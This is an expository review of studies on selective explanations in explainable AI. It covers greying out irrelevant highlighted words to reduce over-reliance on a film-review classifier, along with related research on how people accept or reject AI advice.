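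Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted CoAX to the answers of 335 online participants. About 14% seemed to be guessing at random. Everyone else shown signed scores fitted the adding-up strategy best. Without signs, only 37–39% did, and 22–35% appeared to ignore the explanation. CoAX predicted individual answers more closely than three standard machine-learning models did. When participants had signed scores, however, two of the three beat it on a measure that penalises complicated models, so some of its advantage there probably comes from its flexibility.

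The adding-up formula shows how hiding features could change someone's understanding of the film-review model. If label 1 is "positive" and ζ is 5 (an invented value), the full explanation adds up to 0.52 − 0.65 = −0.13, which gives a 34% chance that the reader guesses the AI said "positive". With the filler hidden, the total is +0.09 and the chance rises to 61%, so the reader would probably guess the model's answer wrong. In the film-review experiments, people saw the label and didn't have to guess it, but the same change in the total may affect whether they agree with it.

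Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used CoAX to run experiments on simulated people. When they varied the number of features from one to nine, simulated readers who saw signed scores guessed the AI's answer more accurately as the number grew. This suggests that showing fewer reasons won't help people predict a model, even if it helps them judge a review. The researchers present such results as hypotheses to check with real participants. CoAX would need changes before it could handle film reviews, because it has been fitted only to tables with five features and to guesses about the AI's answer, not to decisions about whether that answer is right.

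### Using language models to predict relevance

A language model takes context into account, so it should recognise that "not good" is criticism. It might also need no marks from the user. Brandl and Eberle asked four small open-weight models to classify sentences from film reviews and pick the words that supported their answer. They compared these choices with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for the English film reviews, but ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for news articles about forced labour and from 0.12 to 0.24 for evidence about climate claims.

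For one of the two sets of English reviews, the human standard counted a word if at least half of about eight annotators had picked it. A language model might therefore stand in for a panel of annotators when the task is easy. *LIME-LLM* (2026) is consistent with this. Annotators who checked words picked by a language model agreed with one another more about film reviews than about grammar, and agreement about hate speech was lower in an earlier dataset. People probably agree more readily when they check a list than when they make their own, so this agreement is weaker evidence that they share a view of what matters.

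Predicting what a particular person would choose is harder. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained language models on explanations from four annotators who had judged whether one sentence follows from another. The best version scored 93.9 out of 100 at reproducing the annotators' labels, but its explanations averaged only 53.4 out of 100 in similarity to the annotators' own. The lower score matters more here because selective explanations depend on predicting people's reasons. Each annotator had supplied more than 450 labelled explanations, several times what Lai and colleagues collected from each user.

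The largest tests of personal prediction come from Glasp, a company that lets people highlight web pages and see what others have highlighted. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Selection, Not Salience*, asked language models to choose the ten sentences a typical reader would highlight. GPT-5.5's choices included 25% of the sentences a given reader had marked. The first ten sentences included 30%, and the sentences most popular with other readers included 41%. Re-ranking the suggestions to match the reader's past highlights made them worse. The prompt was simple and contained nothing about the reader, so a better one might improve the results.

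*Reading Position Is the Baseline to Beat* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) used a reader's first few highlights to find earlier readers with similar taste. Those earlier readers' highlights predicted all of the reader's later highlights no better than overall popularity did. They were slightly better at predicting the very next highlight, including it in the top five suggestions 29% of the time, against 26% for popularity. But a rule that suggested the sentences below the last highlight did so 47% of the time.

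These results are a warning that a personal belief prediction model can look successful because it has learned something true of every reader, for example that "superb" matters and "this" doesn't. The evidence is indirect, since people highlight sentences for many reasons and none of these readers was checking an AI's answer. Lai and colleagues report which words their personal models greyed out, but not how often those choices matched what the user would have said. A fair test would ask users to mark a few more reviews and check whether their own model predicts those marks better than the panel's does. It should also compare the personal model with a fixed list of opinion words, which takes almost no effort to make and needs no input from anyone.

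## The experiments on catching wrong predictions

Selective explanations can improve decisions only if they help people catch more of the model's mistakes. Lai and colleagues tested this in two experiments, the first with self-input and the second with panel input.

### How the experiments worked

The reviews came from the film website IMDb, where reviewers also score the film out of ten. Reviews with a score of four or less counted as negative and those with six or more as positive, so the right answer didn't depend on the researchers' own reading of the reviews.

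BERT, a language model from 2018, labelled the reviews. The best classifiers at the time were almost 95% accurate, which would have left few mistakes to catch, so Lai's team deliberately made theirs less accurate by training it on only 200 reviews. It labelled 85.2% of the 500 test reviews correctly and got about 74 wrong.

Each participant judged 20 test reviews, ten of which the model had labelled wrongly. At the model's normal error rate, only about three would have been wrong. The extra mistakes made over-reliance easier to measure, but they also meant that a participant who accepted every label would have scored 50%, no better than random guessing.

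The researchers recruited about 40 people for each group through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Everyone saw the model's label and highlighted words. The groups differed in whether the software greyed out some of those words and whose input it used. Afterwards, participants rated their workload, the usefulness of the AI and their understanding of it on five-point scales.

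### Self-input made the AI more popular but caught no more mistakes

The first experiment had 118 participants in three groups, who all judged the same 20 reviews. The control group went straight to those reviews and saw ordinary explanations. The open-ended and critique-based groups first gave their input on the ten sample reviews and then saw selective explanations.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09) or over-reliance (p = 0.06). A p-value of 0.06 means that if the displays made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. Although the results were close to the cut-off, they did not favor selective explanations, because the open-ended group had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance.

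Lai and colleagues warn that the accuracy results are hard to generalise because participants' mistakes clustered in two of the 20 reviews. When everyone reads the same reviews, recruiting more people makes the results for those reviews more precise but doesn't show whether they hold for others. The over-reliance figure is based on only the ten reviews that the model got wrong, so each review accounts for a tenth of it.

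However, both selective displays reduced mistakes on the two difficult reviews and increased them on other reviews, especially in the open-ended group. Those two therefore don't explain why selection failed to help, and leaving them out would make selective explanations look worse. The open-ended group's poor input is a better explanation for its results. That input could leave filler words red on the Durbin review, where people in the group were more likely to accept the model's wrong label.

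Participants who had given input still rated the AI as more helpful, said it made the task easier, and felt more comfortable using it to choose films. They also felt they understood the AI better, although for the open-ended group this difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). But they found the experiment more mentally demanding, probably because they had ten extra reviews to work through.

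Such ratings only weakly predict what people do. In a fact-checking experiment, Sun found that people's stated trust in an AI system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

### Panel input helped on random reviews

The second experiment had 161 participants in four groups, none of whom gave input. The first experiment's critique-based group served as the panel. Two of the new groups read the same 20 reviews as before, one with ordinary explanations and one with selective ones. For the other two groups, the researchers drew 20 reviews at random for each person, again with ten wrong labels.

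Each column below compares selective explanations with ordinary ones. "No clear change" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Self-input, same 20 reviews | Panel input, same 20 reviews | Panel input, random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No clear change | No clear change | Rose from 74.6% to 81.8% |
| Over-reliance | No clear change | No clear change | Fell from 44.4% to 31.5% |
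| Time taken | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Workload | More mental demand | No clear change | No clear change |
| Perceived usefulness | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Perceived understanding | Higher | Higher | Higher |

On the random reviews, participants accepted an average of between four and five of the ten wrong labels when shown ordinary explanations, and about three when shown selective explanations.

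On the fixed reviews, panel input did not help, and there was a slight trend toward worse results. This comparison had its own control group, so the first experiment's disappointing result was probably not due to its particular participants. Something about those 20 reviews seems to make selection unhelpful.

The random reviews give a better estimate of how selection works on film reviews in general. With about 40 people in a group and ten wrong labels each, the draws would have included nearly all of the model's 74 or so mistakes, each five or six times on average. But the fixed reviews came from the same pool, so the effect of selection probably varies a lot from review to review, which the average doesn't show. The researchers did not report a direct test of whether the effect differed between the two sets.

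Neither panel input nor self-input helped people catch mistakes on the only reviews where Lai and colleagues tried both. They never tried self-input on random reviews, where it might have done as well as the panel's input or better, so the table doesn't show that panel input works better than self-input.

The comparison does help explain why the self-input groups liked the AI. When the input came from a panel, users did not rate the AI as more useful or work faster, though speed had improved slightly in the first experiment (p = 0.06). The researchers conclude that people who gave their own input valued having a say in what the AI showed them, and worked faster because they had practised on ten reviews. That is plausible, but no group gave input and then saw ordinary explanations. Such a group would have separated the effect of giving input from the effect of selection.

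Perceived understanding rose in all three comparisons, including the two in which people caught no more mistakes. It was measured by a single survey question, which asked whether participants felt they had a good understanding of how the AI made predictions. Nobody tested whether they actually did, and the grey words gave them less information about the model than coloured ones would have.

### Where the gain came from

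Whether people also started rejecting more correct labels follows from the published figures. On the random reviews, overall reliance, which is the share of all labels that participants accepted, fell from 69.0% to 63.3%. Half the labels were wrong, so overall reliance R is the average of a, the agreement with correct labels, and o, over-reliance:

R = (a + o) / 2, and therefore a = 2R − o

| | Ordinary explanations | Selective explanations |
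|---|---|---|
| Overall reliance (R) | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Over-reliance (o) | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreement with correct labels (a = 2R − o) | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy ((a + 100% − o) / 2) | 74.6% | 81.8% |

The last row matches the published accuracy, which confirms that the figures are consistent. Agreement with correct labels barely changed, so about nine tenths of the gain in accuracy came from people rejecting more wrong labels. A display that only made people more suspicious would probably have lowered agreement with both correct and wrong labels, while the ordinary explanations in the 2026 experiments tended to raise both.

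The size of the effect is uncertain because each group made only about 400 judgments of wrong labels. If those judgments were independent, the true fall in over-reliance could plausibly be from 6 to 20 percentage points. The real range is wider, because a person who accepts one wrong label is likely to accept others. By the same calculation, the 1.5-point rise in agreement with correct labels could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tested nine measures on each set of reviews without reporting a correction for multiple tests, which makes a false positive somewhat more likely.

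Most users would see far fewer mistakes than these participants did. Suppose the model is wrong about 15% of the time, as BERT was on the full test set, and people accept correct and wrong labels at the same rates as in the experiment. The share of correct final decisions would then be:

- Ordinary explanations: 0.85 × 93.6% + 0.15 × 55.6% ≈ 87.9%
- Selective explanations: 0.85 × 95.1% + 0.15 × 68.5% ≈ 91.1%

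Both figures are higher than the 85% the model would achieve alone. The advantage of selective explanations shrinks from 7.2 points to 3.2 because there are fewer mistakes to catch. This advantage also depends more on the small rise in agreement with correct labels. Without that rise, selective explanations would give 89.8%, an advantage of 1.9 points.

The rates might be different with a model that is wrong less often. Film reviews are easy to read, so participants could notice that the model was wrong on half of them, which gave them good reason to check its labels. Someone who sees it fail on one review in seven may stop checking and accept more labels, both right and wrong. That could happen with either display, so the gap between them might shrink or grow.

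### What the missing groups leave open

All the participants saw highlighted words of some kind, so the experiments can't show whether selective explanations are better than the label alone. In the 2020 beer-review experiment, highlighting the influential words made people less accurate when the model was wrong. If that happened here too, greying out some of the words may only have undone harm the highlights caused.

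A newer experiment suggests that highlights don't always cause such harm. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, asked people whether short news-style items were true, before and after they saw an AI's verdict. Their final answers agreed with about 61% of the wrong verdicts, whether they had seen the verdict alone or with highlighted words. If highlights were equally harmless for film reviews, selective explanations would have beaten the label alone too. But Yao had a modest number of wrong verdicts in each group, and reading a news item closely may not reveal the answer as it can with a film review.

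There was also no group that judged the reviews without AI. The AI's labels were no better than chance on the reviews people saw, so participants would have lost nothing by ignoring them and just reading the text. People in the beer-review experiment were right 82% of the time on their own, almost exactly the accuracy that participants reached here with selective explanations. If film reviews are about as easy to judge, selective explanations only matched the accuracy people would have had without AI, while ordinary explanations lowered it by seven points. Advice from a model that is usually right would be useful, but the experiments did not test that.

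The fall in over-reliance might not depend on which words the software greys out. A display with fewer coloured words may look less convincing, so people may read the review more carefully. The steady agreement with correct labels seems to be only weak evidence against this, because someone who ignores the highlights and reads the review will usually agree with a correct label anyway. A group shown randomly greyed words would have shown how much the choice of words matters.

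### Replications and evidence from other tasks

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication as of December 2026, so the evidence that selective explanations reduce over-reliance comes from the two groups who read random reviews, about 80 people in all.

The closest support comes from a study of a different type of model. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested models that first detect a few features people can understand and then calculate the label from those features alone. The model for judging whether an email was fraudulent used six features, including "time pressure" and "reply request". The researchers chose the features without asking users what they considered relevant. But users still see a short list of sensible reasons, as they would in a selective explanation. Someone who reads a demand for an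 immediate answer and sees "time pressure" marked as absent has a good reason to doubt the label.

This experiment included the comparison groups that the film-review experiments lacked. Each of its 363 participants judged ten emails, two of which the model had labelled wrongly. Overall accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with the label alone and 83% with the label and the features. People accepted the wrong labels 45% of the time when they saw only the label and 32% of the time when they also saw the features, almost the same fall in over-reliance as on the random film reviews. The overall figures imply that both groups were right on about 87% of the correctly labelled emails, so the features did not make people reject correct labels more often.

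The close match is partly luck, because each person judged only two wrongly labelled emails and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Bogani and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. They conclude from both experiments that this kind of model improves accuracy only when the task seems difficult, the features are easy to identify, and users actively change the features to see how the label responds. Judging film reviews is not difficult, and participants in the selective-explanation experiments could not change anything on the screen.

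Evidence from legal documents is less encouraging for selection. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), participants used a language model to check statements against confidentiality agreements. About 10% of their responses on how the explanations had affected their decisions concerned irrelevant or misleading material. This material confused people and wasted their time, but it may also have helped them notice the AI's mistakes. One participant concluded that the AI was "not looking at the most relevant portion of the agreement". Greying out the irrelevant passages could have made it harder to notice that the AI was relying on them.

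### Experiments with current language models

No published study seems to have tested whether selective explanations help people catch a current language model's mistakes. The closest studies measured which explanations users prefer. *CafGa* (2025) describes software that lets people customise feature attributions for language models. Ten participants used it to create explanations, and in 64% of later comparisons, people rated the human-made explanations the most helpful. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants who had to identify fake reviews preferred a language model's written explanations to highlighted words on all six measures of quality, including ease of understanding.

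Other researchers have measured how well people catch errors when given written explanations that aren't tailored to them. The results vary by task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten law-school admission questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. They counted how often people rejected a wrong answer and also chose the right one, which is harder than only rejecting the wrong one because each question has several options.

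| Support on the law-school questions | Agreed with correct answers | Replaced wrong answers with the right one |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both rates, which ordinary explanations rarely do. But each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the strength of the evidence on error correction is unclear. The expert explanations came from the 2020 experiment, in which written explanations had lowered accuracy on the law-school questions when the model was wrong. In this experiment, people who read the expert explanations corrected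 more errors than people who saw only the answer.

The language model's explanations did worse on visual puzzles. People who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw another model's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%, although the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). In a separate experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy but made people more confident. A written argument may be easier to check when the question is about an argument than when it is about a pattern of shapes.

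Palod and colleagues tested another kind of explanation that is now common, the text a language model produces while working towards an answer. They showed some participants in their exam experiment the full reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1. The reasoning made people more accurate overall, because they accepted 76% of the correct answers, against about 60% for people who saw no explanation. It did not make them better at catching mistakes, as both groups accepted about 55% of the wrong answers.

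## Why hiding irrelevant features can expose an error or conceal one

Someone who skims a film review may judge it by the more common highlight colour. If so, greying out filler words could reduce over-reliance by changing the balance of colours. To check whether this was possible, Lai and colleagues calculated the share of highlighted words that supported the true label, counting every occurrence of a word.

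The critic in the invented review liked the film, so the true label is positive. Before selection, four of the ten highlighted words ("superb", "loved", "delight" and "moving") support that label, or 40%. (Counting both appearances of "to" makes it 4 of 11, or 36%.) After the software greys out "this", "to" and "was", four of the remaining seven words support it, or 57%. A reader who follows the majority would now reject the model's wrong label.

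The average share changed less on real reviews. In the second experiment, panel input raised it on the random reviews from 35.9% to 43.5% when the model was wrong, and from 77.7% to 79.2% when it was right. After selection, the coloured words on wrongly labelled reviews still favoured the wrong label on average, so a reader who only counted colours would have kept accepting many of the mistakes.

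The shares would not have changed if the software had greyed out words on both sides equally often. On wrongly labelled reviews, the ratio of words for the true label to words against it rose from 0.56 to 0.77, so words for the true label were about 1.4 times as likely to keep their colour as words against it. On correctly labelled reviews, they were only about 1.1 times as likely. Both figures are rough because they treat average shares as if they came from one long review. A plausible reason for the difference is that opinion words mostly point to the right label while filler points either way, so the model tends to err when the filler happens to add up against the opinion words.

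Lai and colleagues say only that the higher share "could have contributed" to the fall in over-reliance. The sparser display may also have contributed. A bigger problem for this explanation is that the share also rose on the wrongly labelled fixed reviews, with both self-input and panel input, but over-reliance did not fall there. A causal test would grey out the same number of filler words for everyone, choosing ones that support the wrong label for one group and the right label for another.

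### Why readers need to know the task

Counting colours takes no knowledge of film reviews. Lai and colleagues also suggest a second mechanism that does, in which readers notice that the model's reasons are bad. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, worked out when this is possible. They distinguish three things:

- f(X) is the correct label for an input X.
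- g(X) is the label the model gives.
- z(X) is 1 if f(X) and g(X) differ, meaning that the model is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

LIME and similar methods calculate their scores using only the model g, so the scores can help someone predict what the model will do. But Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that once people can see the model's label, these scores can't help them work out the correct label or spot an error unless they know something about the task.

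In their example, an alien who understands no human language has to sort articles by topic. From a highlight on "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string with the sports category, but not whether the link makes sense, so its best policy is to accept every label. A human reader can check the highlight against what they know about whether a feature should matter at all and whether it should push the answer in that direction.

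The proof assumes that the model's label is the best answer it can give, so its scores contain nothing that would improve on that label. An alien might still learn that a prediction is less reliable when the scores are nearly balanced. But with two possible labels, even an unreliable prediction is a better guess than the other label.

This limit applies only partly to a selective explanation, because the choice of which words to grey depends on someone's judgment about f as well as on g. With self-input, that judgment is the reader's own, so the display can save effort or remind the reader but adds no knowledge of the task. Panel input could in principle help a reader who knows less than the panel. Lai and colleagues did not test this, since their readers and panel were similar people who could all judge a film review.

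Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a prediction, and which of the two features had mattered more. The researchers made up the predictions and explanations to control how well they matched people's expectations. For 106 participants, they replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the real names. As with the alien, people who couldn't judge the reasons tended to agree with the predictions.

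Seventy of the participants who saw the real names believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed 90.7% of the time when, for example, the model predicted a high income for a 25-year-old with a master's degree and gave education as the reason. Agreement fell to 83.6% when the model made the same prediction but gave the person's age as the reason, even though being young should have counted against a high income. When the prediction was unexpected, they agreed at most 25% of the time. A bad reason therefore lowered agreement far less than an unexpected prediction did.

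### Three routes to rejecting wrong advice

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI system's advice. Some predicted incomes, and others guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then saw them again with the AI's answers, six of which were wrong. Half of the answers came with LIME scores, shown as highlighted words in the biographies. Each of the others came with two similar cases and their true answers.

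Participants overrode the AI in three ways:

1. **They had a strong view of the answer.** One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and decided to ignore the AI's prediction.
2. **They found fault with the reasons.** One noticed that the model had picked up "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", which suggested that the person was not mainly a professor.
3. **They saw a sign that the model was unreliable.** The clearest sign was that it had also got the similar cases wrong.

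Selective explanations mainly depend on the second route, which proved unreliable. On ten occasions, someone who had correctly classified a biography on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing highlighted words. In three cases they were unsure of their own view, and in three they agreed with the highlights. In the other four they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words were meaningless, but accepted the answer anyway. Greying out those words would have given them no new information, although it might have made the advice look weaker.

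The second route also led people to reject correct advice, sometimes over small matters such as the weight for occupation being "not high enough". Selection could prevent some of these rejections by removing the colour from words that readers would object to. That may be one reason agreement with correct labels held steady on the random film reviews, but nobody has tested it.

Highlights can also interfere with the first route. One participant complained that they made people "think less", and another scanned the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography. In an eye-tracking study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), when explanations accompanied the AI's recommendations, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge, though they accepted about as many recommendations as before. A display with fewer coloured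 words might leave more attention for the text, or it might give readers a shorter list of words to scan. Panel input did not change how long people spent on the film reviews, so there is no sign that they read more closely.

People took the third route, noticing that the LIME scores were almost balanced, on only two of the occasions when they had been right on their own and the AI was wrong. Selection can turn a near-tie into a more visible lead, and in the invented review that lead was for the correct answer. But if the filler had supported the true label, greying it out would have made a shaky mistake look confident.

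### Four cases

Whether selection helps therefore depends on whether the user's sense of relevance is sound and whether the model is right.

| User's sense of relevance | Model's answer | Effect of greying out "irrelevant" features |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Wrong | Exposes the error if the remaining colours favour the truth, but may conceal it if the junk was the main clue |
| Sound | Right | Makes a correct answer easier to accept, but plays down any dependence on junk |
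| Mistaken | Wrong | Can leave bad reasons in colour and remove good reasons to doubt the answer |
| Mistaken | Right | Can remove valid reasons that the user doesn't recognise |

The film reviews belong mostly in the first two rows, because ordinary readers know which words express an opinion. Even in such cases, selection can make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose a classifier like the one for newsgroup posts labels a Christian's post as atheist. It highlights ten words. Six are message headers such as "Posting" and "Host" that support the wrong label, three are sensible-looking words that also support it, and one supports the right label. The original display looks absurd, so most people would distrust it. Selection removes the colour from the six headers, leaving three sensible-looking words that support the wrong label and one that supports the right one.

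In this example, hiding the headers raises the supporting share from 10% to 25% but makes the mistake harder to see. The higher share helps readers who count colours, but those looking for bad reasons lose their best evidence, which is the headers. Marking the headers grey instead would keep them visible.

The second row matters because a model can be right for a bad reason, as the newsgroup classifier often was. When the headers are greyed out, a user judging a single correct label is no worse off, but someone deciding whether to keep using the classifier is no longer warned that it relies on headers.

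Selection can mislead users when their sense of relevance is mistaken. Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word is a useful clue in the training data because all the fakes there were about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. But most people would call a city's name irrelevant, so a selective explanation would probably grey it out, and the reader might reject a correct warning because no reasons for it were visible.

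Chen, Feng and colleagues use the same word, "Chicago", earlier in their paper as an example of something a model should *not* use. Both examples are reasonable, since a rule about Chicago could easily fail on reviews of hotels elsewhere. A reader can't tell from the word alone whether the model should rely on it. It would help to show, as they suggest, both the highlight and how often the model is right when "Chicago" is important to its answer.

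People working alone barely beat chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so a panel of them would have little useful knowledge to pass on, even if its members agreed closely.

### Selecting for relevance or for abnormality

An abnormality display would highlight whatever a relevance display greys out. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, measure how far a model's features overlap with those that people consider relevant. If S is the set of features that mattered to the model and G is the set that people consider relevant, their three measures are:

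- **IoU coverage** = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the features in both sets as a share of those in either
- **Ground truth coverage** = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of people's features that the model used
- **Saliency coverage** = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the model's features that people consider relevant

In the invented review, S contains the ten highlighted words. If G contains the seven that pass the relevance test, ground truth coverage is 100% and the other two measures are 70%. A relevance display colours only the overlap, so the saliency coverage of its coloured words is always 100%, however many irrelevant words the model used. Printing the original saliency coverage of 70% beside the explanation would be an easy way to restore some of the warning that the model used irrelevant words.

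Boggust and colleagues use these measures to sort predictions into eight patterns, four for correct predictions and four for wrong ones. The patterns for wrong predictions show which mistakes selection might expose.

| Pattern when the model is wrong | Overlap with people's features | What relevance selection can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confuser | The two sets nearly match | Very little, as there is almost nothing to grey out |
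| Insufficient subset | The model used only some of people's features | Very little, for the same reason |
| Context confusion | The model used people's features and many others | Grey out the others, which may expose the error |
| Distractor | The two sets barely overlap | Grey out nearly the whole explanation |

The invented review is closest to context confusion, as is a photograph of a trailer truck that a model labelled "harvester" because there was a field next to the truck. Hiding the field leaves evidence for the right answer. With a distractor, nearly all the visible features are irrelevant. For example, one model was supposed to judge a beer's aroma from a review, but relied on "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" from elsewhere in the text. An abnormality display would show the user those words.

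Sorting mistakes this way requires the true answers, so it suits people checking a model before anyone uses it. Boggust and colleagues tried it with a dermatologist deciding whether to trust a model that classified skin lesions as cancerous or benign. G was the outline of the lesion in each image. In some images, the model had relied on objects or patches of skin away from the lesion. The dermatologist tolerated a few such cases but, after seeing how many there were, concluded, "I would discard the model."

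In other images, the model had used both the lesion and the skin around it. The dermatologist found these images interesting rather than suspicious, because cancer cells can spread beyond the visible edge, and wondered whether the model had detected changes that doctors miss. A display that greyed out everything outside the lesion's outline would have made both the misleading objects and the possibly useful skin less noticeable, and it took expertise and many examples to tell the two apart.

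This was one 30-minute session with one doctor, so it doesn't show that abnormality displays catch more errors. It does suggest that they are better suited to decisions about a whole model than to judgments of a single review, because a repeated oddity is strong evidence about the model. Lai and colleagues suggest that decision-makers might also benefit from seeing people's reasons in one colour and the model's in another, as in *Shared Interest*.

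### Readers favour reasons they already believe

Explanations can also change what a user considers relevant, and there is evidence that they do so unevenly. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied 153 German property experts who estimated asking prices for flats. The flats differed in city, presence of a balcony, and the local share of Green Party voters. Before and after the main task, the experts stated how much each feature raised or lowered the price per square metre. In between, they priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and scores for each feature.

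The experts who saw scores changed their stated beliefs by €299 on average, against about €165 in the other two groups. To see what drove the change, the researchers treated each later belief as a mixture:

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

Here a is how strongly someone holds on to their earlier belief. In practice, the influence of each part was estimated separately. An explanation counted as confirming a belief if the two agreed on whether the feature raised or lowered the price, as they did about half the time.

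| Experts' earlier beliefs | Pull of a conflicting explanation | Pull of a confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Explanations that confirmed people's beliefs shifted those beliefs about 50% more than explanations that contradicted them. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already thinks. The gap was statistically significant for confident beliefs but not for tentative ones. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the bias is concentrated in firmly held beliefs, which agrees with earlier psychology. Their evidence for this is less decisive, because the difference in the gap between confident and tentative beliefs could be due to chance.

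In another experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest with borrowers described by ten personality and family traits. According to LIME, the model relied mostly on competitiveness and patience and hardly at all on agreeableness, which participants had considered most important. While LIME's scores were visible, participants gave agreeableness less weight. Once the scores were removed, they went back to weighting agreeableness as they had before, but they kept the extra weight they had put on competitiveness and patience, where the scores had matched their beliefs.

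This made their decisions worse. People who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only the predictions. Participants already distrusted highly competitive borrowers, and the scores encouraged them to take that distrust too far. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% without. Confirmation bias led people to reject good advice here, although the usual concern is that it leads them to accept wrong advice.

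Neither experiment selected which reasons to show, but participants learned least from reasons that conflicted with what they thought. A relevance display would hide some of those reasons. With self-input, a person who thinks competitiveness is irrelevant might never learn that the model relies on it. With panel input, all users would miss the features that the panel considered irrelevant. Some conflicting reasons would remain visible, because selection depends on whether a feature is thought to matter, not on which answer it supports. For example, an expert who believes that balconies lower prices would still see a score showing that they raise them.

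People also spend less time on explanations when they already agree with the answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then reconsidered after seeing an AI's suggestion. They spent about 46% less time on the second decision when the AI agreed with their first choice. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in some explanations, and 87% of the participants shown it failed to notice it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case. If a reader misjudges a film review and the model makes the same mistake, the reader may only glance at the grey words, even if they are well chosen.

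Newer studies don't always find that explanations strengthen existing beliefs. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested explanations containing conflicting evidence, which would let people pick the part they liked. People mostly kept their first decision whatever explanation they saw, and there was no strong evidence that the conflicting explanations made them more stubborn. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of bias in news articles, political leaning had little influence on whether people followed the AI, and their confidence rose even when its answer differed from the reference label. This looks more like general persuasion than confirmation bias, though political leaning is only a crude guide to what someone believes about a particular article.

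The type of decision may explain some of the disagreement. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, lists four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: firm commitment to the first belief, ambiguous evidence, a trusted source, and a wish for a particular conclusion. Judging a stranger's film review involves little commitment and no obvious reason to prefer one answer. Someone who hopes that a lump is harmless is committed to a belief and wants a particular answer, so an explanation that left out the symptoms they had decided to ignore would put them at greater risk.

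## Other ways of fitting explanations to a user's judgment

Greying out words makes sense only if highlighted words are a suitable explanation. A quiz player with only seconds to answer might do better with a list of the AI's other guesses, and a doctor may mainly want to know why the AI rejected the treatment they had in mind. Other researchers have therefore changed the type of explanation or the alternative answer it covers, and one group let users change the evidence behind the model's answer.

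### Learning from a quiz player's results

In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) chose which types of explanation to show, without changing the content of each explanation. Their participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears one word at a time and consists of four or five clues, starting with the most obscure. A player can interrupt at any point to answer but gets only one attempt, gaining ten points if right and losing five if wrong. Waiting makes the question easier but gives opponents time to answer first.

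An AI program displayed its best guess throughout and updated it after every four words. Software could add up to five aids:

- **Alternatives:** the program's top five guesses, with its confidence in each
- **Evidence:** the four most similar examples from the program's training data
- **Question highlights:** the words in the question that most influenced the guess
- **Evidence highlights:** the same words wherever they occur in the evidence
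- **Autopilot:** advice on whether to answer now, based on how far the program's confidence in its top guess exceeds its confidence in the next

The software could switch the alternatives and the autopilot on or off independently. The evidence and the two kinds of highlights had five possible combinations, since highlights are useless when the evidence isn't on the screen. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 configurations.

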